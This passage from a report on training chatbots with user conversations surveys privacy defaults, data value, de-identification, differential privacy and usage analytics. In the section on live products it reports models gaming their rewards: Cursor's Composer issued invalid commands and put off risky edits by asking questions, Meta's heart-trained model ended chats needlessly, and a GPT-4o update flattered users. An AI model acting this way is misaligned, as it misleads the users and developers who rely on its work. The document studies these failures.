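Independent discovery is also a strong possibility. The agents searched DNA databases that other scientists can use and narrowed some 200,000 candidates to a few, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. One biologist who criticised the announcement argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. If that is right, two groups could easily find the same one. But a model that had picked up a hint from Mestre's chats might have favoured this candidate, and the published result would look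 the same either way.

Only Anthropic could separate these explanations, by repeating the search with a model that had certainly not trained on Mestre's conversations and seeing how often it picked the same pattern. It could more easily publish the dates on which it collected the training data for the models involved and, with Mestre's permission, the account type and training setting that applied to his chats. The GDPR gives Mestre a right to ask the company how it used his personal data, but the answer would again rest on Anthropic's own records. He said he was giving up Claude altogether.

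## What conversation data adds to models and what a protective default would cost

An opt-in rule would keep most chats out of training, so far fewer people would need to have them deleted or prove that a company had used them. The downside of such a rule depends on how much the chats improve a model. OpenAI says that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, better at solving people's specific problems, more capable in general and safer. Anthropic made similar claims about coding, reasoning and detecting harmful content when it changed its default. Neither company appears to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without consumer chats.

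Anthropic already trains its safety classifiers on flagged chats whatever the user's setting, which weakens the safety claim. An opt-in rule with the same exception would keep those chats available for training. Developers could still correct false alarms, such as a flagged but harmless question about tablets. The classifiers would mainly lose harmful conversations that they had missed and nobody else had flagged.

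Companies also want to know what people use chatbots for. They can count topics and failures in conversations without training a model on them, so a rule that covers only training wouldn't stop them. When OpenAI invites business customers to share data from its API, it lists training, identifying usage patterns and measuring model quality among the uses.

### Gains from volunteers' conversations

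Public research on training relies mostly on WildChat, the collection of volunteers' chats that Mireshghallah and colleagues searched for personal details. The user's next message is often the useful part of a conversation, since it may correct a mistake or ask for something the reply left out. But *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

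Peng and colleagues then had a language model sort WildChat's follow-ups by how satisfied the user seemed, discarded the unclear ones and kept about 186,000 examples. They used these to build a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn to write better-scoring ones. Developers usually build reward models from annotators' comparisons of two replies. The one built from chats beat the conventional ones on a hard test of ignoring superficial style (69.7%, against 62.8% for the next best), but did worse on another standard test (86.0%, against 95.1% for the best). Using it to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters raised that model's average score across six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model.

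Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a reward model. They gave a model the user's next message and measured how this changed the probability of each token in the earlier reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in view, "yes" is still a likely answer but the extra words are not, and training then moves the model in the same direction. If *x* is the conversation so far, *y* the token and *o* the user's next message, the training signal for that token is:

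log [ P(*y* | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / P(*y* | *x*, earlier tokens) ]

Training makes tokens with positive values more likely and tokens with negative values less likely. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following precise instructions. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on a set of hard prompts.

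At Meta, the clearest benefit was in personalisation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, summarised each WildChat user's earlier conversations and scored new replies against that summary. Compared with a method that used the same prompts but ignored the user's history, this raised the win rate on personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0%. On AlpacaEval the two methods differed by less than one point (77.9% against 77.0%), so a person's history seems to help mainly with replies to that person.

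WildChat is an opt-in dataset, so all these gains came from people who had agreed to share. A company with an opt-in rule would have far more willing users than WildChat did. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users, 19 million are willing and another 75 million never made a choice. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much the company would gain by adding the conversations of those 75 million. Peng and colleagues found that more data kept improving their reward model, but their largest dataset was tiny compared with the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI holds.

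### Complaints and thanks as training signals

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, doubt that complaints are worth much as training material. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write new replies to 20,000 prompts for each experiment, and fine-tuned two small models on the results. In some runs the stronger model had the user's complaint, and in others it had only the original prompt. These are the scores for one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, using WildChat data:

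| What the small model trained on | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to prompts that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New replies that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on short questions but the worst on hard ones, below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow explicit instructions less closely. The most dependable gains came from having a better model write the replies, which requires a prompt but no reaction from the user.

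Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual evaluations are at fault. They took 1,000 real cases of negative feedback and had models revise the original reply with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, and asked another model which revision was better. It chose the one that had fixed the problem only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Researchers often use such automated judges, as Liu and colleagues did, so they may be missing real improvements.

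This evidence is persuasive about the judges but less so about training. The fix rate measures whether a revision did what the user asked, which favours the version written with knowledge of the request. On real conversations, human reviewers agreed with that measure only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experiments also compared revisions, so they can't show whether training on those revisions would improve answers for other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to discard about half the feedback because it expressed one person's taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

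Praise can be a worse guide for training than complaints. Liu and colleagues looked at prompts whose answers users had praised in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from a site where people compare anonymous models. These prompts were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for complying with improper requests.

People also thank a chatbot for work that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested very small models that trained each night on the day's work, using only the attempts that simulated users seemed happy with. In a customer-service test, where the customers couldn't check whether the task was done, 80% of the examples the system learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for. In a shopping test, models ended up worse when their training examples included more failures. Commercial chatbots are much larger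 and their users are real, so the figures won't transfer. But the woman with the numb hand had the same problem, because she couldn't know whether the reply was medically right when she clicked thumbs-up.

### Training on approval in live products

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on how customers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but the signal is fairly good because programmers tend to delete code that doesn't work.

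The model still learned to exploit its rewards. The team had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when a task looked likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team found both problems and changed the rewards. They also say that this kind of training is noisy and makes progress only with large batches of data. This is the best public argument that the number of users matters, because a company with fewer consenting users would need longer to collect each batch.

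*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained Llama models partly on the hearts that users leave on chatbot replies. The researchers used a million examples from the live Meta AI chatbot to build a reward model that predicts whether a user will heart a reply, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They then trained models for helpfulness, safety and hearts together, varied only the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The heaviest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, or about 28 more per 100,000 messages, but lowered helpfulness by 16%, as scored by a reward model built on annotators' judgments. This version sometimes ended conversations needlessly, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when signing off. A lighter weight raised the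 rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%.

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

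Standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers on staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". The update changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Meta's experiment is clearer evidence that training on approval can make a model worse.

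OpenAI noticed the problem within two days by monitoring early use, including user feedback. This required real conversations but not training on them.

### Annotators, simulated users and public datasets

Paid annotators can catch errors that a satisfied user can't. Han and colleagues make the usual objection that annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not care about the same things as users. A small group also provides less variety. With the same amount of data, Peng and colleagues got better reward models from ten times as many people, and Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. A developer could hire more annotators from more varied backgrounds, but that would cost more than using chats it already has.

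Simulated users are cheaper than real ones and work best where someone can check the answer. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty maths solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps, and had a simulated user point out where the mistake was without correcting it. Training on the resulting dialogues raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jackson and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, and someone frightened about an illness seems even harder to simulate.

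Simulation can still be very useful for training coding models. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Cursor built Composer 2.5 by training Kimi 2.5, a model with public parameters, further on code and then using reinforcement learning with simulated tools. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents. Cursor hasn't disclosed all of its training data, so customers' interactions may also have contributed.

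Public datasets are free, but they go out of date. WildChat's replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may no longer make the mistakes its users complained about. Liu and colleagues say the lack of logs from newer models hinders research. Another problem is that LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations are shorter and contain more odd cases, because people visited the site to test models. These datasets also need careful filtering. One method Jin and colleagues tested gained 23.4 points in their user-based evaluation with filtering and 2.5 points without it.

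A company that asked its own users for permission would get current conversations with its current model. This makes an opt-in pool a better substitute for the data it uses now than any public dataset, which would be older.

### What the exclusion of business accounts shows

Excluding business accounts from training is weak evidence that a company could manage without anyone's chats. The model a bank uses may have learned from the chats of millions of consumers who ask about similar spreadsheets and emails.

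Anthropic's history is better evidence. Under its earlier opt-in policy, it built models that competed with OpenAI's and Google's, and many programmers preferred them. An opt-in rule therefore doesn't prevent a company from building a leading model when it can still use flagged chats, annotators, synthetic text and the web, as Anthropic could.

Still, Anthropic gave up the policy and accepted the criticism that followed, so it presumably expected the conversations to have some value. They may be worth more to one company than to the industry as a whole. If a rival trains on its users' chats, even a small improvement can win customers, and a company that abstains alone falls behind. A protective default required by law would remove that disadvantage, except against developers the law didn't cover.

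### Economic studies of the GDPR

Economists have measured what happened to European firms after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, usually by comparing them with American ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the law took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data than comparable American firms and doing 15% less computing. The paper estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%, the figure Mario Draghi cites.

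Investment in new companies fell as well. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that European technology ventures made 17.6% fewer deals a week relative to American ones, and that the average deal raised 39.6% less. The data end a few months after the law took effect, so the drop may partly reflect investors waiting to see how regulators would behave. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

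*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied services such as advertising and analytics. A week after the EU's GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer of these firms for European visitors. They tended to keep the largest, including Google and Facebook, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising firms.

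These studies are weak evidence of how a protective default would affect chatbots. The GDPR introduced many requirements at once, including record-keeping, contracts and deletion rights, so the results can't isolate the effect of a default. The law also doesn't require opt-in consent for training on ordinary chats. The websites studied relied on outside firms for tracking, whereas a chatbot company gets conversations directly from its users. Some of the fall in stored data may be what lawmakers intended, since companies had been keeping data they didn't need. The studies also mostly leave out what people gained in privacy.

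The result on concentration is the most likely to carry over. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 19% agreed to training, as in the invented example, OpenAI would still have 95 million contributors, while a new company with 100,000 users would have 19,000. Both would lose the same share, but only the new company might have too little data. It could start from an open model, as Cursor did with Kimi, and use public datasets, and the published experiments found gains from as few as 14,000 conversations. Opt-in would probably make it harder, but not impossible, for a small company to catch up.

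### Fewer chats and a self-selected sample

A protective default makes the training pool smaller, and it also changes who is in it. These are separate costs. A large company can probably afford to lose most of its chats, since it trains on only a sample of them anyway, and it can make up part of the difference by collecting for longer. Collecting for longer doesn't help if the people who agree differ from those who don't. Suppose a share *a* of users agree, and some feature of their chats averages *A* among them and *R* among everyone else. The pool's average then differs from the average for all users by:

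(1 − *a*) × (*A* − *R*)

In the invented example, 19% of users agree. About 5.3% of them have sensitive chats, compared with 11.1% of the rest, so the pool understates the share of users with sensitive chats by 4.7 percentage points. Collecting more chats from each person doesn't change this gap, because the number of chats doesn't appear in the formula.

Developers can correct for a difference they know about. In the example, the company could count each sensitive user's chats about 1.9 times. To find the true share, it would have to analyse some chats that it isn't allowed to train on. Even then, people who volunteer conversations about illness may not resemble those who keep them private.

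No chatbot company has published who agrees and who refuses, so any list of groups missing from the training data is partly guesswork. People asking about illness, sex, debt or immigration status have the most reason to refuse. Victims of abuse may fear that someone will find out. People who read the consent screen in a second language, or who are unsure of the technology, may dismiss it without answering. A future model could be slightly worse at helping these groups, though some people in them would gladly accept that in return for privacy.

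Aridor, Che and Salz (2020) found in *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation* that losing some people can make the remaining data more useful. A firm that tracked visitors to travel websites saw 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR, but advertisers paid more on average for those who remained. This was probably because privacy-minded people who used to delete their cookies, which made one person look like several, now opted out instead. Chatbot data probably wouldn't improve in the same way, because a person who refuses removes real questions from it.

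The current data pools are also skewed. They leave out most business users, and Microsoft also excludes people in six countries. Feedback is even more selective. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in areas such as companionship and personal writing, so even under an opt-out Meta was learning what pleases a small and unusual group. A developer worried about losing frightened relatives' questions under opt-in could pay neurologists to write and check answers to such questions, and would probably learn more from that than from a thumbs-up.

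## Protections that do not depend on the user's choice

A company that trains on chats without asking first can still limit what happens to them afterwards. Some of these limits would protect the woman with the numb hand even if she never opened her settings, and a few would also protect her husband. These protections vary widely in strength and in whether anyone outside the company can check them.

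### What de-identified chats still reveal

A filter that removes names and dates of birth prevents some obvious harms. An annotator who reads the woman's question can't look up her husband by name, and a model can't memorise a name that isn't in its training data. But other details can identify a person when combined, and AI models have become good at combining them.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify the speakers in 822 invented interviews about people's work. A language model wrote each interview from a real person's public web pages, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The models trying to identify the speakers had access to web search in most cases. The five best setups each named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The models also rated their confidence, and the high-confidence answers of the six strongest setups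 were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could ignore the less confident answers.

In a further test, researchers masked every named entity, such as employers and places, in a sample of interviews whose speakers the models could identify. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Replacing real details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but a developer could hardly do that to a medical chat without teaching the model false medical information.

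The people behind these interviews had all introduced themselves on the forum Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves, so they are much easier to find than most chatbot users. Wen and Li also checked 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The woman's question probably couldn't be traced to her, because nothing on the web connects a numb hand to her. That could change if her husband set up a fundraising page that mentioned his diagnosis in March.

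Companies also remove the link between chats and accounts, but a person's topics and writing style can restore it. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, compared anonymous conversations with earlier ones whose writers they knew. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of WildChat users. With the same setting, the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of people with no earlier conversations on file. Tools that rewrite messages to hide the user's style made almost no difference.

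Pham and colleagues studied customers who reach a chatbot through an anonymising service, but the same comparison would work for any company that holds both a de-identified training set and its users' named histories. Unlinking therefore protects the woman better against a thief who steals only the training set than against the company.

De-identified text can also be used to guess the writer's traits. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which a model found the user stating their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had an open model infer users' traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The country score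 may overstate the model's ability, since Brazilians usually write in Portuguese and the paper is inconsistent about whether place names stayed in the text. The model also relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and misclassified half of the women as men. Such guesses create false profiles of women who don't fit the stereotypes, in addition to reducing the privacy of those who do.

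The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, propose three criteria for calling data anonymous. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them from it. Data that fail one criterion may still count as anonymous if further analysis shows that nobody could realistically identify the person. The woman's log would probably fail the first criterion, because few people share her combination of symptom, husband's illness and month of diagnosis.

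Outsiders can't test a company's filter for removing identifiers because it runs on chat logs they can't see. The company could publish how many identifiers the filter missed in a sample that people had checked by hand, or let a regulator run that check. Neither would answer the main objection to de-identification, which is that the details that could identify a user can be the same ones that make the user's question worth training on.

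### Differential privacy

Differential privacy leaves the text alone and limits how much training can learn from any one part of it. The method adds random noise during training, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* a dataset and *D′* the same dataset without one unit of data, such as the woman's chat. Let *S* be any set of possible outcomes, for instance all the models that would name her husband's illness when asked about him. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*:

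Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including her chat in training can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a model that never saw her chat would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the right illness by guesswork. With ε = 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4, so training on the chat could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 10,000. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formula no longer limits the chance in this case.

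To limit how much any one example affects a model, developers usually work out how each example would change the model's parameters, shrink any change above a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. The model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands of chats, but if a woman mentions her husband's diagnosis, the noise mostly hides it. This protects him without anyone having to know that he exists, which no setting in her account can do.

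The largest public test so far is Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. Its developers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It reproduced none of them, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some.

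That guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), not everything one person wrote. If the woman returned to her husband's illness in 20 conversations, each filling one sequence, the guaranteed limit for all of them combined would be ε = 40. The factor e^40 has 18 digits, so in the worst case the guarantee would give her no meaningful protection, although the real leak would probably be much smaller. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, recommends protecting everything a user contributed, or a larger unit, whenever possible. That requires more noise, and it still wouldn't fully protect a husband whose sister and colleagues also ask a chatbot about him.

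The main objection is the loss of quality. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On a trivia test it scored 11%, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 40%. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and measured the share of claims that the real article supported. They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on articles written after its original training data ended.

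| Model | Use of differential privacy | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | None | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma | All training, ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J after fine-tuning | None | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

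The GPT-J rows are closer to what a chatbot company would do, since it could train the base model normally and use differential privacy only in the later stages that involve chats. The VaultGemma team warns that this leaves the earlier training data exposed, but that matters less to chatbot users if their chats never went into it. A model fine-tuned this way loses little of what it already knew, but it also learns little. With ε = 16, GPT-J gained 0.9 points on AI articles, compared with 4.8 from ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.5 points on science, compared with 4.0. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues tried to teach a small model invented facts. At ε of 13 or less it learned none of them, even when each appeared 60 times in every pass through the data.

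A company that trains on chats with differential privacy may not mind if its model learns no new facts from them. It mostly wants the model to learn what a good reply looks like, and those patterns recur across many users. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a commercial chatbot's conversations, and no large company appears to have said that it trains its main chatbot on consumer chats with differential privacy. The method also works better with more data, since the same noise then has less effect. An opt-in rule would leave less data, so the same level of privacy would make the model worse.

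Differential privacy is easier to check than a filter, but only if the company publishes its settings. The VaultGemma report gives the noise level, the batch size and the number of training steps, so experts can examine how the team calculated ε. They still have to trust that the training run used those settings.

### Studying usage without reading chats

A company can find out what people use its chatbot for without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, drops any group that comes from too few accounts, and has a more capable model write a title and description for each remaining group. Another model removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts can see, for example, that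 many people ask for help with a wedding speech, but not what any of them wrote.

The team tested this on 5,000 conversations, using a model to judge whether each text could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. It flagged about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, the model was right 98% of the time. Clio also recovered the topics of almost 20,000 artificial chats with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is a weak reason for having people read chats to learn about usage. But staff with an authorised reason, such as those who enforce Anthropic's rules, can still open example conversations from a group.

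These tests looked for accidental leaks, whereas Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, studied deliberate attacks. They built a local copy of Clio, gave it real WildChat conversations and invented medical ones, and simulated an outsider who could add conversations. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, this attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer people when Clio analysed more chats.

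Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a privacy team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But Anthropic had asked the team to consider an outsider who works only from what the company publishes. Anthropic thinks an attacker could also plant conversations, but that this would be far too difficult for the reward because they would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic.

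Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access gives some people the motive and inside knowledge to attempt the attack, and that an audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical today. Anthropic is probably right about the present risk to an ordinary user, but the audit provides no evidence that the system would withstand an attack it did not test.

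*Urania* (2025) describes a similar system that uses differential privacy to group conversations and release results, so its privacy guarantee holds even if a language model fails to remove a name. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to real image-generation requests and reports that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones. The guarantee covers a single conversation, so a person who had many conversations would have less protection.

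Anthropic found that a badly worded research question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original chats. These systems also do not restrict training. The woman's chat could be one of 10,000 summarized as "questions about neurological symptoms" and still be used to train the next model.

### Sealed Mode and confidential computing

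Christakis's main proposal is Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for health and wellbeing conversations. Christakis lists six protections that would apply there by default:

- no use of the conversations for training, apart from narrow safety exceptions that the company defines beforehand
- personalisation that stays inside this part of the product, with memories the user can view and delete
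- no advertisements, and no use of the conversations to choose advertisements elsewhere
- short retention, with rapid deletion as the default
- little routine human access, with a recorded reason for each exception
- tight control over which employees can open the data and when, with tamper-proof logs and independent reviews

In the full study, Christakis gives the last place to cryptographic protection instead of access controls. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could remember a user's history from one week to the next, which someone with a long illness needs. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions that is similar on a few of these points. The company said that ChatGPT Health would keep its own memories and that its conversations would not train the company's main models.

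Sealed Mode's weakness is that users have to turn it on. If the woman types her question into the ordinary window, as she probably would, none of the six protections applies. Someone also has to confirm that the company keeps its promises. Christakis suggests options ranging from a public commitment to certification or a regulator's seal, and insists on some form of independent checking because the name could otherwise become a marketing label.

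Confidential computing replaces part of that trust with hardware. The server decrypts a conversation only inside a protected area of its processor, which the company's own staff can't look into. The user's device first requests cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, and sends nothing if the proof doesn't match. Apple has used this general approach since 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta built a version for WhatsApp with security features in AMD and Nvidia chips. Of the measures here, this one depends least on a company's promises, because the device does the checking. Users still have to trust the chip makers, and somebody has to inspect the software that the proof refers to. Outsiders have already raised that problem with Meta's Incognito Chat.

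Processing chats in a protected area that the provider cannot read would stop training on them, human review and most leaks from stored logs. It would also prevent some useful monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Clio uncovered a network of automated spam accounts that would have been hard to notice one conversation at a time. A safety classifier can run inside the protected area, but comparing accounts requires some information to leave it. Pham and colleagues note that the method is available only for certain models and providers, and works less well with features such as web search.

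### Defaults that vary with the topic or the user's age

A classifier that would help a company follow the GDPR's rule on health data could also work alongside a general opt-out elsewhere, and the woman wouldn't need to find a special mode. In the invented example with 100 million users, 9 million people with sensitive conversations remained in the training pool under opt-out. If the classifier caught 95% of sensitive chats and each person had only one, the sensitive chats of 450,000 people would get through, compared with the 1 million people who agreed under opt-in.

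The result is much worse for people who confide often. If each person had 20 sensitive chats and the classifier missed 5% of them at random, the share of people with at least one missed chat would be:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

That is about 5.8 million people. The company could reduce the number by setting the classifier to exclude anything doubtful, since losing a few million conversations about recipes would hardly affect training.

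The main objection is that sorting chats by sensitivity means scanning all of them. Zaman and Garimella needed a model to read 1.24 million messages before they could remove the revealing ones. Scanning adds less intrusion than it seems to at chatbot companies, because they already scan conversations for prohibited use. The labels it produces are a bigger danger, because a list of accounts that discuss illness would be more convenient for an advertiser, an insurer or an opponent in court than the conversations themselves. A company could avoid creating such a list by using each result once, to decide whether to drop the chat from the training data, and never storing the result. Users couldn't check that the company does this, but a regulator could by inspecting the system.

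Age is a simpler basis for a default, and Microsoft and Google already use it. Such defaults work only if the company knows which users are children, and many children give a false date of birth. Zaman and Garimella's method of guessing age from conversations was unreliable and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A company would have more information, including messages in which people state their age. But a teenager mistaken for an adult would lose protection, and an adult mistaken for a teenager may have to upload an identity document or a selfie to prove her age.

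### Opt-out signals from the browser

California lets people refuse the sale of their data on all websites at once. Businesses that sell personal information, or share it for advertising that follows people between sites, must obey an opt-out signal from the visitor's browser, such as Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle with the state, which had accused it of ignoring this signal, among other things. A 2025 California law requires browsers to offer a setting that sends the signal from January 2027. Some privacy-focused browsers already send it by default.

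The signal, like the right behind it, doesn't cover a chatbot company that trains its own model. A legislature could extend it to training, and the woman would then need to make only one choice in her browser instead of a separate choice in each chatbot. This wouldn't help if she used a phone app, which doesn't go through the browser.

Companies would object that a signal a browser sends automatically doesn't express anyone's wishes. The same argument helped defeat an earlier signal, Do Not Track, after Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer in 2012 and advertisers, who had no legal duty to honour it, refused to do so. The argument has some force, but a training setting that the company has already turned on doesn't express the user's wishes either. Enforcement would be harder than with advertising, where a researcher can send the signal and watch whether trackers still load.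 Only people inside the company can see whether it left a chat out of training.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers may not use what clients tell them against those clients' interests, whatever the clients have signed. Chatbot companies have no such general duty. Jennifer King told a committee of the US House of Representatives in November 2025 that these companies have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model, as Christakis quotes her. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, proposed such a duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under their rule, a company that people trust with their data could not use it, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests, even with their consent.

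Selling the woman's question to an insurer would clearly be disloyal, and a consent screen that hides the training switch in small print probably would be too. Training itself is harder to judge, because she bears a small risk that a model will reveal something about her but also benefits if later models answer medical questions better. A court might accept training on well-filtered chats and reject it where the company had taken no precautions, which would encourage companies to adopt the technical measures above without requiring any of them.

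Critics say a duty of loyalty is too vague to tell a company in advance what it may do. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related proposal, arguing that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. A statute could put users first, but judges would then have to decide, case by case, how much of a company's business model is disloyal. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 avoided much of this difficulty because its first part, titled "Duty of Loyalty", consisted largely of specific limits on collecting and using data.

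Enforcement would depend on regulators or on lawsuits, in which a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. Outsiders could learn more about training from those records than from any settings page, but only after the harm had occurred. The husband would have a weak case because he never entrusted anything to the company. His best argument would be that his wife did, and that keeping his illness private is also in her interests.

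## The arguments for each regime, applied to chat logs

A duty of loyalty would limit what a company may do with a chat even after the user had agreed. Defenders of notice and consent dislike such rules because they override a decision that belongs to the user. Defenders of default protection reply that most users never made that decision. Both sides developed their arguments with shops, advertisers and websites in mind, and some of their premises change when a company wants to train a model on conversations.

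### The case for user choice

Notice and consent appeals to companies and regulators for two reasons, according to Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*. It fits the popular idea that privacy means control over information about oneself. It also fits the idea of a free market, in which personal data is part of the price of a service and buyers decide whether the price is right. Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist, rejects the approach, but these reasons help to state its strongest form for chat logs:

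- People value privacy differently, and the same chat log can matter a great deal to one user and hardly at all to another.
- Companies that compete for users will offer better terms if users care about them.
- A strict default throws away benefits that many people would accept.
- Each person's chats improve a product that all users share.
- Therefore a company that discloses its training should be free to train on chats unless the user objects.

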